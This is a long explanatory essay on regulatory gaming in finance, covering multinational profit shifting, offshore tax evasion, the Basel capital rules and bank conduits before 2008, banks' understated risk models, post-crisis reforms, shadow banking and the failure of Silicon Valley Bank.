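In 2015 the OECD and G20 agreed a package of reforms against this practice, called the base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) project. It tightened the rules on such payments and required large multinationals to report their profits, taxes and staff country by country. Multinationals still booked about $1 trillion of profit in havens in 2022, with little sign of progress, according to Tax Journal's *New report proposes billionaire tax*, a summary of the EU Tax Observatory's 2024 report. The 2026 edition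 of the OECD's statistics includes country-by-country data on almost 9,400 multinationals. According to KPMG's *OECD Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), these data point to a slight increase in mismatches between where companies report profits and where they do business.

This is a trend and not a natural experiment, and profit shifting might have grown much faster without the reforms. The figures also take several years to appear, so they are little help in judging the global minimum tax, which the first countries began applying in 2024.

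The minimum tax is designed to stop companies from replacing one avoidance route with another. Suppose a German company has a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a country with a 5% tax rate. Germany can charge a top-up of 10%, or €10 million, to bring the total to 15%. If the company's home country doesn't charge the top-up, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country can also charge it first and keep the money. Moving the profit to another haven therefore doesn't help, whereas replacing the Double Irish with the Single Malt did.

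Governments have since weakened the design. Companies can exclude some profit from the top-up if they have enough staff and buildings in the low-tax country, and the rules treat certain tax credits generously. In June 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main top-up taxes. The wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD adopted a version of this exemption in January 2026. If the subsidiary in the example belonged to an American company, only the low-tax country could now top up the tax on its profit. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it works differently and can result in a lower tax bill.

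The Tax Justice Network's *Annual Report Accounts 2025* says the American exemption has cost each country billions in lost revenue, but also that the first official costings were not due until 2026. The campaign group's figure is therefore best treated as a guess. It is also too early to say how much profit companies will move into groups with American parents, although the exemption gives them a reason to do so.

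### Coverage, automation and follow-up

The three displacement estimates differ in the direction one would expect if narrow measures move gaming and broad ones reduce it.

| Measure | What it left open | Displacement | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's emails about sales | Most costs | About 96% among firms that raised their declared sales | Some of the added costs may be genuine |
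| Bank treaties after 2009 | Havens without a treaty, and any owner not already under suspicion | About 80% | Very wide margin of error |
| Automatic exchange, in Denmark | Property, crypto-assets and banks that don't report | At most about 30% | May miss money that moved into property |

Unlike the earlier treaties, automatic exchange covered nearly every financial centre and didn't depend on requests. The European Union's Savings Directive, in force from 2005, helps to separate the effects of these two differences, because it was automatic but had narrow coverage, and it still moved money. Banks in participating havens withheld tax from the interest they paid to EU residents, and the havens passed on most of it without any request. But Singapore and Hong Kong didn't take part, and the directive ignored accounts in the name of a shell company. Johannesen and Zucman found that EU residents'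 deposits fell in the participating havens, and that money leaving treaty havens went only to places that applied neither the directive nor a treaty. Alstadsæter and colleagues conclude that evaders widely circumvented the directive.

Broad coverage isn't enough either. Multinationals' country-by-country reports are broad and automatic, but they only show officials where a profit is and don't make it taxable anywhere else. A secret bank account stops being useful once the tax office learns about it, but a lawful royalty payment still reduces tax after officials know about it. The success of automatic exchange is therefore good evidence about people who hide income, but much weaker evidence about people who exploit the wording of a rule.

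Someone also has to act on the reports. Ecuador had the data but collected only about 1% of the money at stake. In Denmark, most of the improvement came from people who changed their behaviour before any audit, presumably because they expected the tax agency to use the reports. Boas and colleagues note that errors in the reports make automatic corrections difficult, and that Denmark can't easily audit a bank in Singapore. They estimate that non-compliance is still about ten times as high on offshore income as on income that Danish third parties report.

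Broad coverage is hard to achieve because each country that joins makes staying out more profitable for the rest. If ten havens share €100 million of hidden deposits equally and nine agree to report them, the tenth could attract up to €90 million by refusing. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured a single agreement covering all havens at once over a series of separate treaties. The G20 came close to this only after the financial crisis had made tax evasion a political priority. By then, offshore wealth had been large for decades. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) dates its sharp growth to the 1980s and 1990s.

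The United States now has some of the advantages of that tenth haven because it has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Faye and colleagues find that its share of the world's offshore wealth has risen while Switzerland's has fallen. Avoiding reporting can't fully explain this shift, since Britain and the Asian financial centres also gained share and most of them participate in the standard.

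## Banking rules and the 2008 crisis

Tax schemes cost governments money year after year, but none in the British and American records threatened the state's ability to write new rules. Banks can do more harm in a single episode, because they owe money to each other and to depositors who may all ask for it at once. The crisis that began in 2007 is therefore a harder test of whether damage from gaming stays recoverable, although economists still disagree about how much of it gaming caused.

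### Capital requirements and the first Basel rules

Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans, using $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million of capital from its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe, but if they fail to repay $10 million, the bank owes more than it owns. Regulators set a minimum level of capital because bank owners tend to want less of it than would suit everyone else. The owners keep the profits in good years, while deposit insurers, other banks and taxpayers share the losses in very bad ones.

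In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from rich countries, agreed on a common rule, known as Basel I, that required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank calculated these by multiplying each asset by a fixed weight, which was 0% for the bonds of rich countries' governments, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank with $100 million of company loans therefore needed $8 million of capital ($100 million × 100% × 8%). It needed $4 million for the same amount of mortgages and nothing for the same amount of government bonds.

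These categories were crude. A loan to the safest company had the same weight as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, but the riskier loan paid more interest. A bank could sell its safe loans, keep the risky ones and earn more without adding capital. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Basel Committee in 1999 and concluded that banks had learned to exploit the broad categories, and that for some banks the requirements had probably begun to lose their meaning.

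David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described the techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). If a bank made $100 million of loans, sold them to a separate vehicle and promised to cover the first $5 million of losses, American rules treated this as a risk the bank had kept and required $5 million of capital. But if the vehicle made the loans itself, the same promise counted as a guarantee of somebody else's loans and required only 8% of $5 million, or $400,000.

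Jones warned that such techniques could make reported capital ratios misleading and gradually undermine the rules. He also saw that supervisors tolerated them because Basel I demanded more capital for very safe loans than their risk justified, and arbitrage let banks keep making those loans. Supervisors therefore knew about the problem at least seven years before the crisis but had no easy way to separate harmful arbitrage from the useful kind.

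### Moving $100 million of loans off the books

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, which were at the centre of the crisis's first phase. A conduit is a separate legal entity that a bank sets up to buy loans and securities. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU, mostly to money market funds and other investors who want a safe place for cash. The assets typically take three to five years to be repaid, but most of the paper falls due within 30 days, so the conduit must keep selling new paper to repay the old.

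Investors trusted the commercial paper because a bank guaranteed it. If the bank gave a credit guarantee, it had to pay investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required full capital. If it gave a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only while the assets were not in default. American regulators regarded this as help with a temporary cash shortage and required no capital for it.

Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that covered nearly all losses anyway. They defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a credit rating falling below a certain grade or the share of late payments passing a threshold. Half of the outstanding paper matured within about 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could almost always collect their money before the assets officially defaulted.

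The capital required for the same $100 million of company loans therefore depended on where the bank put them and how it worded its promise:

| Arrangement | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's books | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States before 2004 | Nothing for the guarantee itself, but typically $0.4–0.8 million for a small credit guarantee alongside it |
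| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States from 2004 | $0.8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Spain and Portugal | $8 million |

Suppose the loans lose 8% of their value. If they are on the bank's books, the $8 million of capital it holds against them covers the loss. If they are in an American conduit in 2007, investors refuse to buy new paper, and the bank has to pay $100 million for loans worth $92 million. It loses the same $8 million but holds only $0.8 million of capital against them. The other $7.2 million comes out of the capital meant to protect depositors against losses on the bank's other assets.

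Conduits made little commercial sense without the capital saving. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders' money cost banks about 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, so $8 million of capital would cost an extra $400,000 a year. Judging by the few banks that published their fees, a conduit of this size earned about $100,000 a year. A bank that held full capital would therefore have lost $300,000 a year. With $0.8 million of capital, the extra cost would have been $40,000, leaving a profit of $60,000.

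The type of guarantee banks chose also suggests arbitrage. Among banks with more than $50 billion of assets, those with less equity relative to total assets used more liquidity guarantees, but not more credit guarantees, which gave investors much the same protection without reducing the capital banks had to hold.

### The patch of 2003

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, nearly closed this route. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and the board responded with a review. In 2003 it told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. The amount of conduit paper outstanding had already stopped growing in late 2001 and stayed flat while banks waited to learn whether they would need more capital.

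In July 2004 four federal bank regulators permanently allowed banks to keep these conduits out of their risk-weighted assets, regardless of the accounting rules. Banks had to hold capital against only a tenth of the amount that a liquidity guarantee covered.

That left a separate American requirement, which compared capital with the total assets on a bank's balance sheet. Banks avoided it through an exception in the new accounting rule, which let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's "expected loss" (the chance of default multiplied by the resulting loss). If $100 million of assets had a 0.2% chance of losing half their value, the expected loss was $100,000. Banks sold notes of roughly this size to outside investors and kept the rest of the risk. At least 13 banks restructured their conduits to avoid the accounting rule, and Citibank ended up with less than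 $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

Conduit paper then grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits, because their regulators required the same capital for assets on and off the balance sheet. Two countries are a small comparison group, but together with the timing in America they strongly suggest that banks set up conduits mainly to reduce the capital they had to hold. They also show that regulators could have closed this loophole. American regulators understood the guarantees well enough to write a special rule for them, but chose a low capital requirement.

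### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, because it could no longer value the securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

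The banks' guarantees worked as written. Acharya and colleagues found that 97.5% of conduit paper was issued by conduits that repaid their investors in full by the end of 2008. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid, and all the defaults were in conduits with weaker guarantees. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost only about $2 billion to $5 billion. The loss rates are assumptions, because sponsors did not publish the figures, but the division of the losses is fairly certain.

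Some banks' guarantees exceeded their capital. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's regulatory capital of $91 billion. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had $69 billion of paper and $31 billion of capital. A 15% loss on the assets behind that paper would have used up a third of ABN Amro's capital, even though the rules treated the conduits as almost free of risk.

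### Banks' own risk models

The Basel Committee responded to crude risk categories by making them finer. Under Basel II, which banks in Germany began using in 2007, large banks could estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. The main input was the borrower's probability of default within a year. A higher probability meant a higher risk weight, which required the bank to hold more capital, so in principle a bank no longer gained by replacing loans to safe companies with loans to risky ones.

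The new system relied on banks to report that probability honestly. Ward (2002) criticised this shift from rules towards banks' own estimates in *The Supervisory Approach*, while the Committee was still drafting Basel II. In another paper, Ward argued that both markets and supervisors fail, and preferred simpler, harsher requirements.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' risk models against actual loan defaults. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the model-based approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported default probabilities for the loans still waiting to be moved, where the estimates had no effect on capital requirements. This allowed a comparison, within the same banks, between estimates they had a reason to understate and estimates they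 did not.

| Company loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average default probability reported | Share that defaulted, by year | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model determined the capital | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Standard rules determined the capital | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% | 7.9% |

The banks' models understated the risk of loans where doing so saved capital. Yet the banks charged those borrowers more interest, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were risky. If capital had depended on actual defaults, as intended, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more for these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold.

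Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each approach. For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower on the loan where it determined the bank's required capital, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. The understatement was also largest where banks gained most from it, for instance at banks with little spare capital, a pattern that bad luck in a recession would not produce.

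Behn and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates were worse for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. The banks did not lower the estimated risk of an existing loan when it moved to the new approach, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at ranking companies from safe to risky, but they set the overall level of risk too low. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have judged them to be good models. Supervisors could hardly check everything, because some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

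This is strong evidence that banks game a refined rule, but it explains little about how the crisis started. Most of the data come from after the crash, and American commercial banks were still using Basel I in 2007. (Regulators had allowed internal models for banks' trading activities since the 1990s, and some of the largest losses on mortgage securities came from there.)

### Risk weights against a simple ratio

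If banks were gaming the risk weights, a measure that ignored them might have given a better warning. The simple leverage ratio that Tarullo recommended, capital divided by total assets, ignores them. Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, compared it with the risk-weighted ratio in a 2012 speech to central bankers. According to the economist Kay in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, Haldane found that the leverage ratio predicted which banks would fail, while the risk-weighted ratio had no predictive value.

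Two hypothetical banks each have $40 billion of capital. The first has $1,000 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 35%, so its risk-weighted ratio is 11.4%. The second has $500 billion of assets with an average weight of 80%, so its ratio is 10%. The first bank looks safer by this measure, but the second looks safer by leverage ratio, with 8% against the first bank's 4%. If all assets lose 5% of their value, the first bank loses $50 billion and fails, while the second loses $25 billion and survives. The risk weights help only if the first bank's assets are in fact safer, and in 2007 many of the assets with low weights were mortgage securities that were not.

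Other evidence is partly consistent with Haldane's. Acharya and colleagues cite a study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche in which the leverage ratio predicted bank share performance during the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did. They also cite earlier work on bank failures in the early 1990s, in which the two ratios did about equally well. Among the large banks in their own sample, the average risk weight fell from about 56% of assets in 2000 to 45% in 2006, so either banks had become much safer just before the crisis or the weights were measuring risk less well.

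Kay's explanation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once officials turn it into a target. Banks had a reason to improve their risk-weighted ratio by any available means, including designing products around the rating agencies' models. Kay argues that the leverage ratio stayed informative because it was not a regulatory target.

That is mostly right for Europe, but American banks did have a leverage requirement, and they used the expected-loss notes to get around it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers also manipulated its published leverage. Just before a quarter ended, it exchanged securities for cash, promising to buy them back a few days later, and booked the exchange as a sale. This temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in mid-2008. Goodhart's law therefore gives a reason to doubt that the simple ratio would keep predicting failure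 so well once every regulator relied on it. A leverage ratio does have the advantage of fewer inputs to manipulate, but it still depends on what counts as an asset.

### How the checks failed together

Bank capital was one of several protections. Credit rating agencies judged the securities, banks' risk models estimated possible losses, auditors checked the accounts and supervisors checked the banks. If each of these five protections missed a danger 10% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss it one time in 100,000.

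Their mistakes were related. Many of the models behind ratings and risk estimates used data from a period in which American house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country. If there was a 5% chance of such a fall, and all five checks would fail if it happened, then the chance of all five failing together was at least 5%. Adding more checks of the same kind would not have reduced it below 5%.

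The checks also relied on one another. A conduit's paper received the highest rating partly because a bank guaranteed it, and money market funds could buy it because of that rating. The guarantee needed little capital because regulators accepted that highly rated assets were unlikely to default before the paper fell due. An error in rating the assets therefore affected all of these checks. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

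Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about the quarter-end sales and did not object to the accounts. No American law firm would give Lehman an opinion that the deals counted as true sales, so it obtained one from a London firm under English law. Fleischer expected professional scruples to be one of the constraints on arbitrage, but Lehman got around the American firms' refusal by using a firm in another country.

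Supervisors could make matters worse by trusting a model, as they did with Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. In June 2007 Britain's financial regulator approved its use of Basel II models, which gave its mortgages low risk weights. The bank therefore appeared to have more capital than it needed, and in July it raised its interim dividend by 30%. It had funded its mortgages largely by borrowing from investors, who stopped lending in August. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and in February 2008 the government nationalised it. More capital might not have stopped the run, but the approval encouraged Northern Rock to pay out money it would soon need.

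### What the crisis cost

American output fell by about 4% between late 2007 and mid-2009, and unemployment reached 10%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the lost output was worth $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or 40% to 90% of one year's output. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast the economy would otherwise have grown, or whether it would have returned to its earlier growth path.

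Ten American banks with insured deposits failed from 2003 to 2007, and 465 failed from 2008 to 2012. Most were small. Without public money, more banks would have failed, including some of the largest in the world. The US Treasury bought about $205 billion of shares in 707 banks, separately from its support for the insurer AIG and the car makers. European Union governments provided about €1.6 trillion of support between 2008 and 2010, or 13% of the Union's annual output. About three-quarters of this was guarantees and similar help with borrowing, much of which never cost anything.

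These figures fit the delayed reading, which predicts low losses for years and then losses larger than those of many quiet years combined. No American banks failed in 2005 or 2006, so anyone who judged bank regulation by failures in those years would have thought it nearly perfect. But the governments kept their power to tax, borrow and legislate, as the bounded reading predicts.

### Was gaming the main cause?

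The economist Gary Gorton offers a rival account, in which the crisis was mainly a panic in short-term lending markets, much like nineteenth-century bank runs. When lenders can't tell which borrowers hold bad mortgages, they withdraw their money from every borrower, and a bank that has to sell assets in a hurry may fail even if its loans would eventually have been repaid. Gorton's account explains why trouble spread so far beyond the mortgage market. It is compatible with the evidence on conduits, because arbitrage had filled the system with short-term debt and left banks with too little capital to honour their guarantees.

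Another account traces the crisis to housing. American house prices fell by roughly 30% from their peak in 2006, and lenders had made many mortgages that borrowers could repay only if prices kept rising. The economist John Taylor argues that the Federal Reserve contributed to the boom by keeping interest rates too low between 2002 and 2005. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, replied that low rates do little to explain why house prices rose much faster in some countries than in others.

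The size of the losses is also evidence against conduits being the main cause. In 2010 the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks worldwide would write off about $2.3 trillion between 2007 and 2010. Losses on conduit assets would be 3% to 9% of that total. In the three days around the start of the run, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its capital performed only about 1.1 percentage points worse than shares in a similar bank without conduits.

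Spain had a banking crisis even though its regulators had blocked the conduit loophole and its banks held few American mortgage securities. The banks had lent heavily to Spanish property developers through ordinary loans kept on their own books. Property prices collapsed, and in 2012 the government needed a European loan of about €41 billion to rescue the banks.

At the end of 2007, AIG had insured about $379 billion of assets, mainly for European banks that wanted to reduce their capital requirements. This was regulatory arbitrage, but AIG's disastrous losses came mostly from a smaller set of contracts on mortgage securities.

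Regulatory arbitrage concentrated the losses on American mortgages in banks that had too little capital to absorb them, and it kept the risk out of the official capital ratios. It probably did not cause the mortgages to go bad. The crisis would very likely have been smaller without it, but nobody can say by how much.

### The banks that held back

Many banks did not take part in regulatory arbitrage. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) examines a method that was open to almost every American bank. From 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks' parent companies count trust-preferred securities as high-quality capital, up to a limit. The parent company set up a trust, which sold the securities to investors and lent the proceeds to the parent. The parent could deduct the interest on this loan from its taxable income and postpone payments for up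 to five years.

Suppose a bank has $80 million of shareholders' money. It buys back $20 million of its shares and issues $20 million of these securities instead. Its official capital is still $80 million, but only $60 million now comes from shareholders, and it has a new debt to service.

About 40% of the 857 banking groups in the study never issued trust-preferred securities. Those that did tended to be closer to their capital limits and to have less valuable businesses to lose. They were riskier, did worse in the crisis and were more likely to receive public capital. The pattern was the same when Boyson and colleagues left out the largest banks, so an expectation of rescue was not the main motive. Managers taking risks with other people's money did not explain the pattern either, since groups whose managers owned more of the shares used the securities more.

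This supports the idea that gaming has natural limits. A bank with loyal customers and steady profits has little reason to take extra risk, even when the rules allow it. But the 40% figure is based on every group ever in the sample, including many that later merged or disappeared. Among those that remained, the share with trust-preferred securities rose from under 10% to about 80% by the end of 2005.

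The scheme had also become cheaper to use. In 2000 the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney began pooling the securities of many small banks and selling them together, and small banks then issued them in large numbers. In the theoretical model, this is a rise in the launch rate *a* caused by the lower cost.

The restraint of small banks also did little to protect the system. Setting up a conduit was expensive, so only very large banks did it, and nearly all the American banks that were large enough did. Ten banks sponsored 38% of all conduit paper at the start of 2007. Boyson and colleagues found that the banks with conduits also used trust-preferred securities, so the same banks were weakening their capital in two ways.

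### A limit on damage or an outside rescue

The recovery looks like good evidence that the damage from gaming can be repaired. Banks reopened, governments wrote new rules, and the US Treasury eventually received more from the banks than it had put into them. The rescue was arguably part of the system all along. Central banks have lent to banks in panics since the nineteenth century, and governments insure deposits because they expect some banks to fail. The Federal Reserve had missed the danger as a supervisor, but it contained the danger by lending.

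However, the capital rules did not set that limit. By the autumn of 2008 the checks on banks had failed, and the system was saved because governments could borrow and central banks could create money. Neither power depended on the ratings, models and accounts that had gone wrong. In the theoretical model, these powers are part of the reserves, which can be large even when the overseer is bad at closing schemes. The recovery is therefore evidence about the strength of the state in rich countries, but it is little evidence of how well supervisors contain gaming.

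Those reserves also include political support, which Congress nearly withheld. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected the first rescue bill by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised bill four days later. Without that bill, the Treasury could not have bought the banks' shares. The Federal Reserve could still have lent, but only against assets it judged good enough.

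A reliable backstop can also make the next episode larger. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they charge a risky bank little more than a safe one, and the bank gains more by avoiding its capital requirement. Most conduit sponsors were large banks whose lenders had this expectation. Boyson and colleagues' evidence about smaller banks shows that arbitrage can occur without the expectation, but does not rule out that the expectation makes it worse.

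The size of a government's backstop matters most where banks have outgrown it. Iceland's three main banks had assets of roughly ten times the country's annual output when they collapsed in October 2008. The government could not have saved them, so it protected domestic deposits and left foreign creditors with most of the losses. The currency lost about half its value and controls on moving money abroad lasted for years, but the economy recovered. Iceland's recovery is the best evidence that a country can sometimes repair its banking system even when the loss exceeds its reserves, though it did so partly at the expense of people abroad.

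Ireland chose to rescue its banks and spent about €64 billion on them, or some 40% of a year's output. Its public debt rose from about a quarter of annual output in 2007 to around 120% in 2012. In November 2010 the government needed emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland recovered because larger institutions could rescue its government, whereas the United States had no institution of comparable size to rescue it.

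## Banking after 2008: whether the repairs held

After the 2008 crisis, the rich countries wrote their strictest bank rules in decades. The years since show whether an overseer learns anything lasting from suffering serious damage. Such repairs can fail if banks find new loopholes, if lending moves to firms that the rules don't cover, or if governments loosen the rules.

### What the new rules were for

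The Basel Committee agreed on the core of its new rules, Basel III, in 2010 and finished them in 2017. The rules include a leverage ratio, which doesn't use risk weights. It requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 3% of everything it owns plus many of its off-balance-sheet promises, so the bank can't escape the requirement by moving loans into a conduit that it still guarantees. American regulators require more of the largest banks, 5% for the parent company and 6% for the insured bank inside it.

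In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession and estimate what each bank would lose in it. The Federal Reserve uses its own models, so a bank can't improve its result by adjusting its internal models. Since 2020 the result has also affected how much capital the bank needs. Large banks must keep a buffer of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets above the minimum capital requirement, and larger projected losses raise that buffer.

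The liquidity rules deal with runs. Under the liquidity coverage ratio, a bank must own enough cash and easily sold assets to meet 30 days of panicked withdrawals. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, requires stable funding over a one-year horizon. Northern Rock would have found it much harder to keep depending on nervous lenders under these rules, and a bank that guarantees a conduit's 30-day paper now needs liquid assets to back the guarantee.

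The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic risk models like those of the German banks. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €50 billion, the 8% rate would require €4 billion of capital under its models. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank needs €5.8 billion, and more optimistic models would not reduce that. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. The largest American banks already had to meet the higher of the standard and model-based requirements.

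### Stronger banks and the shock of 2020

At the largest American banks, common equity (shareholders' money) rose from about 5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% in late 2017. Gaming the risk weights could account for part of such a rise, but the leverage ratio limits how much. However, the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found in 2016 that share prices and other market measures gave little sign that big banks had become much safer, perhaps because the banks' businesses had become less valuable.

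Banks entered the pandemic in much better condition than in 2007, but they never suffered losses large enough to test their capital. American unemployment rose from under 4% to nearly 15% in two months, yet only four insured banks failed in 2020, all of them small. Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, which helped households and companies keep repaying their loans. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates, bought bonds on a huge scale and temporarily left government bonds and bank reserves out of the leverage ratio.

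Money market funds did worse. A 2014 rule let a fund restrict withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Investors could see that figure, so they had a reason to withdraw before it reached the threshold. In March 2020 they withdrew about 30% of the money in one class of these funds within two weeks, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds for the second time in twelve years. In 2023 regulators removed the link between the threshold and the restrictions.

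Nathan Barnard, who works on AI governance, thinks the record is good overall. In a conversation with the podcast host Aaron, he praised the American laws that followed crises, including the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from securities business, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 crash. He thought much less of the rules written in quiet times, especially from the mid-1990s to 2008. He said that banks do move business to places with lighter rules, but that every important central bank adopted stringent stress tests, and he had found no sign that fear of losing business had held any of them back.

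Dodd-Frank abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, the lenient supervisor of American savings banks, and this repair seems to have worked particularly well. Before the crisis, lenders could switch to the office, as Countrywide, a leading subprime mortgage lender, did in 2007. Granja finds that after the abolition, the office's former banks faced stricter supervision and increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%.

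Barnard makes a persuasive case for the quality of the post-crisis laws, but if good rules arrive mainly after a disaster, the overseer has to survive the disaster to benefit from them. Barnard accepts this, and is not especially confident about regulation written before a serious incident has shown the danger.

### Lending that left the banks

People still want loans when the rules for banks get stricter, and other lenders can supply them. Greg Buchak and three co-authors studied this shift in the American mortgage market in a 2018 paper, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take insured deposits. Their share of new home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to about 50% in 2015, and the paper found that they gained more in counties where local banks were under heavier pressure from capital rules, lawsuits and new supervisors. Using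 a model fitted to these data, Buchak's team attributed roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology.

Begley and Srinivasan (2019) studied the four largest banks, whose share of mortgages fell from 30% to 23% between 2009 and 2013. Nationally, shadow banks seemed to fill the gap, but within counties, small banks responded twice as strongly as shadow banks did. Some of the business had therefore moved to other regulated firms. In later work, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues concluded that changes in capital requirements affect lending much less than disruptions to the market where lenders sell their mortgages.

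The evidence on company loans is more direct. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a confidential register of large American loans shared by several lenders. The register records who owned each piece of a loan every year from 1993 to 2014, so it shows sales made long after the loan began. The paper compares banks holding pieces of the same loan in the same year, which rules out the possibility that weaker banks sold more only because they had lent to worse companies.

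Banks with less capital sold more of their loans. When the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was 2.1 percentage points lower, the share of the loan held by nonbanks, which averaged 23%, was about 3.25 points higher.

Some other problem might have both lowered banks' capital and made them sell loans. To address this, Irani and colleagues used a surprise in the American version of Basel III. In June 2012 regulators proposed to let the right to collect payments on other people's mortgages count for much less capital than before. Banks with many of these rights then looked short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company loans. In the next quarter, their chance of cutting their stake in a given loan was more than 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average chance of 2.5%.

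These loan sales differ from the conduits of 2007 because the banks sold the loans outright and gave no guarantee. The rule has partly achieved its purpose if the new owners can bear the losses, but there is a danger that they can't. During the 2008 crisis, borrowers had more trouble renewing loans that non-banks had funded, especially where those lenders could quickly lose their own funding. Irani and colleagues don't conclude whether the shift was good or bad overall.

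Some of the risk also returns to the banks. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, borrow from banks so they can lend more. A bank that makes a $100 million company loan itself needs $8 million of capital at the basic rate. If a fund makes the loan with $50 million from investors and $50 million from the bank, the bank's part can qualify for a risk weight as low as 20%, which requires only $0.8 million. Lending through the fund is much safer for the bank, because the investors bear the first $50 million of losses. But the bank's required capital falls by 90% while its lending falls by only half, and it depends on the fund to judge the borrower.

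American banks' loans to other financial firms passed $1 trillion in early 2024. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated American and European banks' exposure to non-banks at about $4.5 trillion. Tricolor, a car lender, and First Brands, a car-parts maker, had collapsed the previous month, leaving banks and funds with losses. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that some of the ways lenders were repackaging loans recalled the years before 2008. In December 2025 the Bank began an exercise to find out how private funds and the banks that finance them would act in a severe downturn.

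The Federal Reserve had been more reassuring that June, when an exploratory stress test found that large banks could withstand heavy losses among non-banks. But that finding is less informative about how companies would fare if their lenders disappeared.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure was the worst under the new rules, and it involved neither private credit nor bad loans. The bank served American technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited money raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low.

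A ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 if new bonds start paying 4%. An owner who waits ten years still gets the $100 back, but a bank that needs the money sooner to repay depositors has to sell at a loss. Accounting rules let a bank leave such a loss out of its capital if it intends to keep the bond until it matures. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of these unrecorded losses before tax, more than its $13.7 billion of common equity capital. Its official capital ratio, which excluded the losses, looked healthy at 12.1%.

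On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March. The federal government then guaranteed all its deposits, including the great majority above the insurance limit. Two more large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed by the start of May. Before adjusting for inflation, the three banks together had more assets than all the insured banks that failed in 2008.

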